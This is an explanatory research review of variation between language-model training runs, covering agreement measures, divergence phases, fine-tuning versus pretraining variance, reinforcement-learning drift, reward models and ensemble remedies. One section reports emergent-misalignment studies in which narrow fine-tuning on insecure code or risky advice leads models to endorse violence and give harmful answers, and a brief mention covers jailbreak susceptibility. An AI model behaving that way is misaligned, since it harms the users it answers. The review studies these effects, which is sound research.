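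κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ between runs was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the answers were spread evenly over four options, two runs would agree by chance on 25% of questions, and a κ of 0.5 would mean that they gave the same answer to 62.5%.

Kappa was higher early in training, at about 0.7 around step 1,000. The researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers by default at that point. High agreement between runs therefore does not always mean that training has gone well.

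Scores on gender bias tests also varied widely between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues treated such variation in BERT as evidence of underspecification. Van der Wal and colleagues think weaknesses in the tests, such as too few questions or poor ones, are a more likely cause in their own experiment. Retraining alone can't settle which explanation is right, but a better test would help, because a real difference between runs should persist when the questions improve.

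### How the runs' word probabilities converge

Fehlauer and colleagues examined five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size more closely. Instead of comparing answers, they compared the probabilities that two runs give to every possible next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p and q are the two runs' probabilities for token y. The divergence is zero when the runs agree exactly. Its average over pairs of independently drawn runs is at least I(Y; R | x), the part of the output entropy that comes from not knowing which run produced the model. If the average divergence is low, this part must also be low.

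The divergence went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models were learning | Divergence between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally probable | Nearly constant |
| 16 to 256 | How common each word is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | To use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | To use longer contexts | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

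The models' prediction error fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 each model matched real text better while the runs became less similar to one another.

In the last phase, runs of the larger models became more alike again, but runs of the smallest models hardly did. By the end, runs of the smallest models differed about as much as they had before training. Before training, the runs agreed fairly well only because untrained models give nearly equal probability to everything.

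These results show the opposite combination from the speech study. The next word is often hard to predict, so models from different runs can each spread probability over many words and still closely match. Suppose one run gives four words probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 35%, 30%, 22% and 13%. Each model has an output entropy of about 1.9 bits, so its sampled words vary a lot. Not knowing which run produced the model adds only 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the next word.

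The clearest real example is training step 256. By the end of training, runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart than before training.

Fehlauer and colleagues grouped tokens by *surprisal*, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Training runs agreed most on tokens with very low surprisal, but their divergence was roughly constant from 1 bit to more than 8 bits. Runs therefore disagreed about as much on tokens that were very hard to predict as on moderately hard ones.

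This may also help explain why the same family of models had a kappa of only 0.5. A multiple-choice test records the option with the highest score. If two options are almost tied, a small difference between runs can reverse the answer, as greedy decoding did for the models at 51% and 49%. Runs can therefore have similar probabilities but give different answers to many questions. The small models in this set had many chances for such ties, since they did no better than random guessing on the harder tests.

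All of this evidence comes from models with at most 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped there because of the cost. They mention another group's ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but those checkpoints are not public. The trend towards agreement in larger models is encouraging, but applying it to current commercial models would require a large extrapolation.

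### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Post-training takes less compute to repeat, so researchers can test much larger models. They have used repeated runs to study *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start to endorse violence in ordinary conversation.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested this in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. They then gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The gap in the table is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's.

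| Model | Parameters | Gap at first seed | Gap at second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed a significant effect at both seeds. The next three showed it at one seed, and the other seven models in the study showed it at neither.

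Two seeds give only limited evidence of which group a model belongs in. If a training recipe produces the effect in half of all runs, the same recipe could end up in any of the three groups, because both runs would show the effect 25% of the time, exactly one would show it 50% of the time, and neither would show it 25% of the time.

The second seed gave the larger gap for all five models in the table. If each seed were equally likely to give the larger gap, the same seed would do so for all five models one time in 16. This may be luck, or the seed may have put the training examples in a similar order for every model. In the speech study, a given seed had a similar effect at different compression settings.

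Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked directly for alternative solutions by fine-tuning one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. If the training recipe were underspecified, some run might fit the financial data equally well but behave better on other topics. They therefore searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score than the other.

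Zhang and colleagues found no run that clearly avoided the broad misbehaviour. Some runs seemed to at first, when the largest difference in alignment score between runs was 16 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions. That difference came mostly from having too few questions. The largest difference was only 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour and 4.1 points on 200 general questions. On the 320 questions, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that fitted the risky advice better tended to behave worse elsewhere.

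One study finds that the result depends on the seed, while the other finds that alternative ways of training produce the same result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also recorded when the misbehaviour began, and the timing suggests how both findings can be right. Fine-tuning lasted about 40 steps, and the researchers looked for the last saved checkpoint without a significant gap. That checkpoint came between steps 8 and 24 in the two models that misbehaved at both seeds, and between steps 28 and 36, close to the end, in the three that misbehaved at only one seed.

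For those three models, a seed that delayed the misbehaviour by a few steps could keep it out of the final result. The two runs may have been moving toward the same solution, with one further along. Even for Qwen3-235B, which misbehaved at both seeds, the last checkpoint without a significant gap was at step 24 for one seed and step 12 for the other. This reading fits the work of Zhang and colleagues, who found little difference between runs after accounting for how well each had learned the training data.

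The training data also differed. Insecure code has little to do with questions about violence or deception, whereas bad advice about money or health is closer to them because it teaches the model to give people harmful answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that all 12 models showed the effect when trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. The seed may therefore matter most when the training data only weakly favour the broad behaviour.

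A better solution may exist even though Zhang and colleagues did not find one. They tried only one model and one kind of data, and they changed the learning schedule, which may not lead training to very different solutions. They also cite earlier work that found a solution in which the misbehaviour stays narrow, although training reaches it much less easily than the broad one. If that is right, this is another case in which a recipe can fail in almost every run even though the training data allow a better solution. Researchers could test the timing explanation by fine-tuning one model with many seeds, saving checkpoints with equal training loss and comparing their behaviour on several hundred questions.

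### Which stage of training the variation comes from

A developer who can repeat only one training stage needs to know which stage causes most of the variation. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence on individual answers in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*. They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every checkpoint five times, producing 50 models of each size for each task. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in the earlier BERT experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, but the models disagreed on many individual examples.

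The probability that two runs give different labels equals the variance of the label when each label is written as a list of 1s and 0s, as above. For two runs that share a pretrained checkpoint, it measures the variance from fine-tuning alone. For two runs with separate pretraining, it measures the variance from both stages. The difference between these figures, divided by the second, is the share that comes from pretraining:

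| BERT size | Labels differ, same checkpoint | Labels differ, separate pretraining | Share from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Small | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Medium | 8.0% | 10.7% | 25% |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 15% |

Most of the variation on this task came from fine-tuning, and fine-tuning's share grew with model size while the total hardly changed. Larger models would therefore look less reproducible in a comparison of only models from the same checkpoint, but very slightly more reproducible in a comparison of separately pretrained models.

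Variation between training runs makes it hard to tell whether a larger model is better on every question. In one comparison, BERT-Large was right and BERT-Base wrong on 7% of examples, while the reverse was true on 4.5%. But two copies of BERT-Base fine-tuned with different seeds also disagree on about 8% of examples, so many of these differences could be noise.

To separate real losses from noise, Zhong and colleagues calculated the share of runs of each model size that got each example right. They counted the examples on which the larger model did much worse, then repeated the count with two mixed groups, each containing half of the smaller models and half of the larger ones. Any difference between the mixed groups must be due to chance, so the first count minus the second is a lower limit on the real losses. BERT-Large was worse than BERT-Mini on at least 4% of examples, although it was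 10 percentage points more accurate overall.

An earlier version of the calculation gave 6% because it treated all 50 models of each size as independent. They came from only ten pretraining runs, and models from the same run tend to make similar mistakes. The researchers corrected this by averaging the five models fine-tuned from each checkpoint and treating the average as one observation.

Other behaviour seems to depend more on the pretrained model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 *cognitive biases*, which are illogical patterns of judgement known from human psychology. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own instruction dataset, and fine-tuned both models on both datasets, with three seeds for each combination.

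Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretrained starting point gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. This score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 when groups overlap, so even the groups based on pretrained models overlapped considerably. Publicly available versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

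The seed had a moderate effect. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and strong with another, and bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test. Averaging across the three seeds recovered part of the pattern in the original post-trained models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

This experiment shows that many traces of the pretrained model remain after post-training. It doesn't measure variation from repeating pretraining, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and data as well as in seed. A second OLMo trained by the same recipe might have had almost the same biases as the first. A cleaner comparison repeats pretraining on the same data, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did for refusals in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that refusal rates correlate at 0.98 between models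 that share a pretraining run and at 0.81 between models from separate runs on the same data.

So neither pretraining nor fine-tuning is the main source of variation in general. D'Amour and colleagues' BERT experiments had already suggested this, since pretraining accounted for a much larger share of the variance on a test with spelling errors than on HANS. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT for a classification task adds a new output layer with random starting weights, so the fine-tuning seed directly affects the answers. Behaviour that fine-tuning changes less directly may keep more of the differences that arose in pretraining. Because each stage's share varies between behaviours, a developer has to measure it separately for each one.

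### The path-dependence conjecture

Writers on AI alignment call the same issue *path dependence*. The LessWrong post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. If path dependence is high, a small change early in training can alter how the finished model behaves on new kinds of input. Predicting that behaviour would then require knowing what the model learned first, as well as what data it saw.

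Another forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, applies the idea to large language models. It starts from the finding described earlier that fine-tuned BERT models form clusters on the loss surface, while fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, which was pretrained more heavily, do not. The post suggests that heavy pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run ends up using it. With less pretraining, several sets would look equally useful, and which one a run uses would depend on chance.

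Large language models typically see each piece of pretraining text about once, so their training stops well before the loss levels off. The post concludes that they are more like BERT than RoBERTa, so different fine-tuning runs should reach their answers by different internal mechanisms and behave differently on new inputs. The post also predicts that smaller models trained on more data, such as LLaMA, will give more consistent results than larger models trained on less, such as GPT-3. According to the post, it took about two hours to write, and experiments could test its claims.

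Some later results fit the first part of the conjecture. The speech model's projector had already been trained on about 90,000 hours of recordings, yet short adaptation runs still produced very different results on Common Voice. Zhong and colleagues' results also fit, though less directly. They pretrained every size of BERT for the same number of steps, which probably left the larger models further from the point where the loss levels off, and the larger models' fine-tuning runs disagreed more. But the larger models also differ from the smaller ones in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining.

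The claim that more pretraining makes fine-tuning runs agree has less support. BERT and RoBERTa differ in both pretraining data and length of pretraining, so comparing them doesn't show which one matters. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, longer pretraining made OLMo less stable.

The post's inference from the loss surface to behaviour is also weak. It treats models in the same region of the surface as having similar mechanisms, but BERT models in the same region still differed considerably on the word-overlap sentences. A direct test would be to fine-tune several checkpoints from one long pretraining run, each with many seeds, and compare the models' answers on new kinds of input.

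## Does training for consistent outputs make separate runs agree?

Reinforcement learning is usually part of a language model's post-training and tends to make the model's answers more repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily make separate training runs more alike. If differences in reward determine which answer a run settles on, every run should settle on the same one. If chance determines it, each model becomes consistent, but different runs settle on different answers.

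### Why reinforcement learning lowers output entropy

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of the answers with high rewards. In mathematics, the rule can simply check the final result.

A model that answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% has an output entropy of 1.30 bits. If training doubles the weight of A relative to the others, the probabilities become 75%, 19% and 6%, and the entropy falls to 1.01 bits. Doubling the weight of C instead would raise the entropy to 1.44 bits. But the model generates C only a sixth as often as A, so training has fewer chances to reward it.

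Some of the lost entropy is harmless. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a model's responses to a question according to whether the responses are correct:

H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻

Here ρ is the probability of a correct response, h(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, and H⁺ and H⁻ are the entropies among correct and incorrect responses. In experiments with a small Qwen model, H⁻ was usually several times as large as H⁺. If H⁺ is 2 bits and H⁻ is 6 bits, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% lowers the total entropy from 5.0 to 2.9 bits, even though the correct responses are as varied as before.

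Reinforcement learning can make a model's wrong answers more consistent. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) collected 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They grouped the responses by final answer and calculated the entropy, which fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model had answered correctly in few or none of its 256 attempts. Nearly all the answers to those questions were wrong, so higher accuracy can't explain the drop in entropy there.

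The evidence is weaker for Kim and colleagues' argument that training sacrifices the hardest questions to improve on easier ones. Before training, the smaller model answered 18 test questions correctly one to four times each, and three of those had no correct answers after training. But a question with one success in 256 attempts has a 37% chance of none in a fresh set of 256, so resampling alone could produce a similar number.

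The training algorithm helps explain why easier questions dominate. Both models were trained with a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, the question has no effect on the update. With groups of eight, a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time will get at least one correct answer in only 8% of groups, compared with 98% for a question it answers correctly 40% of the time.

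Rewards on easy questions can still change the answers to hard ones. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared the internal vectors that two language models use to represent different pieces of text. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Tomihari proves that when no two vectors point in opposing directions, part of each update raises the rewarded token more than any other, whatever the context. Since the model generated that token itself, rewarding it tends to reinforce an existing preference. The proof covers only one of the update's two parts, so it shows how confidence could spread between questions but not how much of the observed loss this spread causes.

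Measurements on a larger model fit this account. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. After training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect responses, and the gap between those probabilities was smaller. Entropy also fell on prompts unrelated to mathematics, though by less. The researchers traced most of the drop in entropy to tokens from answers that scored above their group's average. Training makes these tokens more probable.

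Training doesn't have to reduce entropy. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% within a round of updates. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit to 28%, rare but successful tokens could gain more, and entropy rose during training. In another run, they added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, and accuracy on a mathematics competition ended higher than without the bonus. A developer can therefore improve accuracy without making the outputs more repeatable.

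### When chance chooses the answer

These measurements describe individual trained models. The following example is much simpler than real training, but it shows how reducing each model's variance can make separate runs less alike.

Suppose two answers to a question, A and B, earn the same reward. Every run starts from the same checkpoint, which gives each answer half the time. In each round, the model generates 10 answers, and training sets its probabilities to the proportions in that sample. One run might draw six As and move to a 60% chance of A, while another draws three and moves to 30%.

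Let p be a model's probability of answering A before a round and p′ its probability afterwards. The number of As follows a binomial distribution, so p′ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/10. The mean of its square is therefore p² + p(1 − p)/10, and the model's expected variance after the round is

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/10 = 0.9 × p(1 − p)

The within-model variance is multiplied by 0.9 each round. But p doesn't change on average, so the pooled answers remain half A and half B, and the total variance stays at 0.25. By the law of total variance, the across-run variance must therefore grow by the same amount that the within-model variance shrinks.

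| Rounds | Within-model variance | Across-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.249 |

After 50 rounds, about half the runs always answer A and about half always answer B. A run that still gives both answers has a variance of at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so at most 1.4% of runs can still do so.

Population geneticists call this process *genetic drift*. The same arithmetic describes how a small population loses one of two equally useful gene variants. Which variant survives differs from one population to the next.

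Huang and colleagues prove a related result for language models. When a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, its weights stay the same on average, but its expected entropy falls, under a condition on how entropy changes between updates. This holds whether the samples are rewarded or penalized. Even when every sample is penalized, their theory predicts that entropy will fall on average through rare but large drops, and they observed such drops in an experiment. Their analysis covers the entropy of one model, not whether separate runs move apart as they do in the two-answer illustration.

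GRPO should drift less than the illustration suggests. It encourages an answer only if its reward is above the group's average, so a group whose answers all earn the same reward has no effect on the model. Chance can therefore favour A over B only while some answers in the group earn less. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that comparing each reward with a baseline slowed the loss of entropy.

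### When reward chooses the answer

Now suppose that A earns a slightly higher reward than B, so each A counts as 1.1 answers when training resets the probabilities. Suppose also that each round uses 1,000 samples instead of 10. The odds of A then grow by about 10% a round, with little sampling noise.

After 10 rounds, the runs answer A about 72% of the time, with a within-model variance of 0.20 and an across-run variance of about 0.002. After 50 rounds, they answer A about 99% of the time, and the variances are about 0.008 and 0.0001. Both variances can fall because the pooled answers are no longer split evenly between A and B.

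The answer a run settles on depends on the number of samples as well as the reward. If A keeps its 10% advantage but each round uses only 10 samples, about 70% of runs eventually settle on A and 30% on B, which gives an across-run variance of about 0.21. A rough rule from population genetics is that reward determines the result when the advantage multiplied by the number of samples is much greater than 1. Here the product is 100 with 1,000 samples and 1 with 10 samples.

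A model that always answers A could come from either process, and its output entropy would be zero in both cases.

### Which process language models resemble

Reward clearly determines some answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model's most common answer was correct on 72.0% of test questions before training and 80.8% afterwards, so training must have changed that answer from wrong to right on at least 8.8% of questions. If reinforcement learning had only sharpened the model's existing preferences, its most common answers would have stayed the same. The correct answer earns the reward in every run, so training pushes separate runs towards the same changes.

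Questions with many acceptable answers are a better test of whether chance can affect which answer a model gives. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) used 15 such tasks, including choosing a random digit and rolling a die, to compare two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, at several stages of training. For each task, they started the model's reply in 100 different ways, such as "Without a doubt, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

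Before post-training, different openings produced very different distributions of answers. One might favour 7 and another 1. After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from example responses, every opening produced nearly the same distribution, which closely matched one that the pretrained model had already produced. Later stages mostly concentrated probability on the same peaks. The researchers call this process "randomness crystallization" and the matching pretrained distribution a "seed", after the seed crystal around which a larger crystal grows. This seed is unrelated to the random seed of a training run.

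The share of probability on the original distribution's main peaks rose by a factor of about 1.43 in OLMo 2 and 1.28 in Tulu 3. One task, choosing a number from 1 to 500, didn't follow the pattern. The sharpest change in these tasks came during supervised fine-tuning, so that stage, and not just reinforcement learning, makes answers more uniform.

If probability settles on peaks that already exist, runs from the same pretrained checkpoint share a tendency that could make them agree. The researchers also found signs of agreement between the two model families. They searched one family's pretrained models for the distribution that best matched the other family's after supervised fine-tuning. During later training, the second family's probability continued to concentrate on that distribution's peaks.

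This match is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it first appears. The researchers chose the best match from 100 candidates after seeing the fine-tuned result, so some similarity was almost guaranteed. The Allen Institute for AI developed both model families and based OLMo 2's post-training on the Tulu 3 recipe, so similar training examples could also explain the match. The researchers also didn't repeat any training with a new random seed, so the experiment can't show how often a different peak would emerge by chance.

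*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from more developers. According to Samanta and colleagues, it compared dozens of language models on open-ended questions and found that individual models repeated themselves and different models gave similar answers. Chance alone would not produce this similarity between models, since independent drift should lead them to different answers. Shared training text, similar methods and training on other models' outputs could all make their answers more alike.

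Preferences can pass between models through *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of teacher models to favour the opinions of opposing demographic groups. They then trained student models on the teachers' answers to reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions, with no opinion questions included. The students' opinions shifted towards their teachers', but only slightly. On questions covered by the teachers' opinion training, the two teachers in a pair differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points in their agreement with one of the groups, while their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model.

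Liu and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on repeated post-training. They used survey questions to which most US Democrats gave one answer and most US Republicans gave another. They varied the share of training examples that gave the Democratic answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Their agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the Democratic majority, excluding answers that match neither party's majority.

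Training exaggerated the imbalance in the examples. Supervised fine-tuning produced a Llama model with an agreement score of 72% when 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, and 26% when 40% did. The researchers repeated the experiment on three models with two more random seeds and found the same general pattern each time. This resembles the case with a small reward advantage, where every run amplifies the same modest tendency.

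The amount of variation between seeds depended on the training method. Besides supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, the researchers used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Every sequence began with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across three seeds, in percentage points:

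| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding DPO alone reduced the variation for all three models. DPO also reportedly made models very confident in their answers, so both kinds of variability fell in this experiment. Since DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, every run receives the same preferences. GRPO generates new answers during training, which adds another source of randomness, and it increased the variation for Qwen and OLMo.

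Using DPO before GRPO roughly halved the variation that GRPO alone produced in those two models. A model that is already confident generates similar answers, which leaves fewer differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. But adding DPO first increased the variation for Llama from 2.5 to 3.6 points. Using DPO after GRPO didn't reliably reduce variation either, because it produced both the second-smallest figure in the table and the largest.

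These estimates are rough because they come from only three seeds. Averaging each estimate over 11 training mixtures helps, but in the longer sequences all the mixtures for a given seed start from the same intermediate checkpoint, so they are not independent tests. The researchers repeated only post-training, not pretraining.

The agreement score could also hide drift on individual questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and each run settles on the Democratic or Republican answer to each one by a separate coin toss. Two runs would give the same answer to about half the questions, but the overall score would have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, which is within the range in the table. To rule out drift, the researchers would need to compare the runs' answers question by question. They plan to release the stored outputs, which should make this possible.

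### Reward models as a source of variation

So far, the reward for each answer has been the same in every run. This is reasonable when a program can check a mathematical result, but no such check exists for helpfulness. Developers therefore often train a *reward model*, which learns to score responses from pairs in which people have marked the better one. The reward model also comes from a training run, so it may be underspecified too.

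In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained five models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and model size.

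The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses to the same prompt. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for replies to users, at every model size. Their picks still matched far more often than the one time in 16 expected by chance.

Reward models agreed more when they shared a pretraining run. When one reward model selected a response, others from the same pretraining run scored it higher than those from different runs did. A developer who checks a reward model against another from the same run may therefore overestimate how good its choices are.

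Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more. As the language model learned to produce responses that one reward model scored highly, it moved away from the kind of text on which the reward models had agreed. The disagreement grew most when the researchers only weakly penalized the language model for moving away from the starting model.

Training with a new reward model can lead a run to a different answer, even without any drift. Suppose 60% of reward models trained by one recipe slightly favour A and 40% slightly favour B. With large batches and long training, each language model will nearly always give the answer that its reward model favours. The within-model variance is close to zero, but the across-run variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Larger batches won't reduce the across-run variance, because they only make each run follow its own reward model more closely. Repeating reinforcement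 learning with a single reward model would not reveal this variation.

More recent reward models also differ between runs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models based on Google's Gemma 2B, using the same preference data and settings. The models' scores for the same factual answer about who created Superman varied widely. However, two reward models can give different scores and still prefer the same response, since one may score every response higher than the other does. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of chosen responses is therefore more direct evidence that language models trained with different reward models would behave differently.

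Averaging several reward models, known as an *ensemble*, reduces the part of their error that varies between them. If k reward models each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging five models with unrelated errors reduces the variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. This helps explain why Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from ensembles of reward models with different pretraining runs than from ensembles that shared one run. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model.

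The researchers also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, so that a response earns less when the reward models disagree about it. Banerjee and colleagues penalize the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and use the disagreement to make the penalty larger for responses whose reward is more uncertain. In a simulation with three possible answers, training on noisy rewards left the model worse than at the start in 39% of cases. The adjusted penalty reduced this to 0.15%.

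A later experiment on real language models compared 80 reinforcement learning runs using an ordinary penalty with 80 using the adjusted one, for each combination of language model and reward source. The average reward varied less between the runs with the adjusted penalty. But a stronger penalty keeps every run closer to the shared starting model, which would reduce the spread even if the uncertainty estimates were useless. Comparing groups of runs that moved equally far from the starting model would separate the two effects.

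Neither method can correct an error that all the reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Models trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Because the reward models gave these responses similar scores, comparing the scores did not reveal the errors. Retraining with another reward model built the same way would probably produce the same errors.

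## How to choose a remedy and judge a claim of predictability

Some remedies for unpredictable behaviour change how one trained model answers, and others reduce the differences between training runs. The easiest remedies can make a model look more predictable without making its training recipe more reliable, so the right choice depends on what the developer wants to claim.

### Changing how one model answers

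Lowering the sampling temperature takes no extra computation and usually reduces within-model variance. Averaging several answers from the same model also reduces this variance, but takes more computation per question. Neither method changes the weights, so neither reduces the differences between separately trained models.

In case (c) above, where each run answers yes either 90% or 10% of the time, the variance of 0.25 consists of 0.09 within the model and 0.16 across runs. Averaging five answers from the same run divides only the 0.09 by five, which leaves 0.018 + 0.16 = 0.178, and averaging more answers cannot reduce the variance below 0.16.

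Majority voting can increase the across-run variance. With five answers per vote, a model that answers yes 90% of the time produces a yes majority 99.1% of the time, and a model that answers yes 10% of the time produces one 0.9% of the time. The within-model variance falls from 0.09 to 0.008, but the across-run variance rises from 0.16 to 0.242. Greedy decoding has nearly the same effect.

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a trained model's weights to new, unlabelled inputs, often by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which makes them sharper. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method on blurred photographs with five seeds. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was 34.6% accurate, so choosing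 the most confident model would not have selected the most accurate one.

### Combining several training runs

Averaging the outputs of independently trained models reduces both kinds of variance. In case (c), the average of five answers, one from each of five training runs, has a variance of 0.25 / 5 = 0.05, compared with 0.178 for the average of five answers from one run. The developer has to train five models and run all of them for every question.

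In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected measurements of this effect from medical imaging studies. On one lymph-node task, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.024 between single models and 0.005 between ensembles. On a pancreatic cancer task, the standard deviation fell only from 0.022 to 0.012.

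Combining runs can't correct an error that most of them share. A majority vote among five runs is correct 99% of the time if 90% of runs answer the question correctly, but only 16% of the time if 30% do. None of the 100 BERT models described earlier scored above 4% on the passive sentences, so a majority vote among them would not have helped.

In Shamsi and colleagues' experiments on the blurred photographs, averaging several adapted copies of the model raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2% and cut the standard deviation across seeds from 4.8 points to 0.3. In another of their experiments, the same adaptation method reduced a different classifier's accuracy from 33.6% to 1.0% on foggy photographs whose mix of categories was also changing. The standard deviation across seeds was only 0.2 points. Averaging copies raised accuracy only to 1.4%, and penalizing the copies for responding to the same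 features raised it to 15.8%, still less than half the score before adaptation.

The members of an ensemble can also be less independent than their number suggests. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which several output layers share one frozen network. The layers start with different weights but train on the same features and labels, so they can learn to make nearly the same decisions. The reward-model ensembles in the previous section had a milder version of this problem when their members shared a pretraining run.

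The independently trained models in an ensemble can be small. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of small language models did better than larger single models on out-of-distribution inputs. But D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average of several models may do worse on a stress test than one carefully chosen model, because some of the averaged models generalize poorly. They suggest averaging only models that meet the application's requirements.

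### Fixing the seed or choosing a run

Fixing the seed at best lets a developer recreate one checkpoint. It doesn't show that the training recipe is reliable, because the developer never sees what other seeds would have produced.

A developer can instead train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. If half of all runs produce a good model and the test can identify the good ones, training five models and keeping the best will yield a good one 97% of the time, compared with 50% for a single run. This requires five times as much training.

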